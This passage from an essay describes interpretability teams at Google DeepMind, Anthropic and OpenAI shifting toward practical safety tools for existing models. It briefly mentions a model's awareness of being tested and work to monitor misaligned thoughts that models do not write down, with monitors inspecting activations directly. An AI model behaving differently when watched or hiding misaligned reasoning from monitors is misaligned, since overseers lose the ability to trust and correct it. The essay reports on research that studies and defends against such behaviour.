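The teams at the largest developers have moved towards tools for existing models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said an influential example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

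Anthropic's team made a similar shift. Lindsey explains that it used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey thinks the decline of readable reasoning makes this more urgent, because monitors will have to inspect activations directly.

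That decline also strengthens the case for models with readable activations, but developing them would be slow. A developer would have to test a new architecture at several sizes, train a flagship model with it and release that model before the monitoring team could benefit. Tools that work on Claude as it is now can help with the next release.

OpenAI has done the most work on readable architectures, through Gao and colleagues, but it also seems interested in ordinary neurons. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If Cammarata is right about ordinary networks, OpenAI would have less reason to fund sparse ones.
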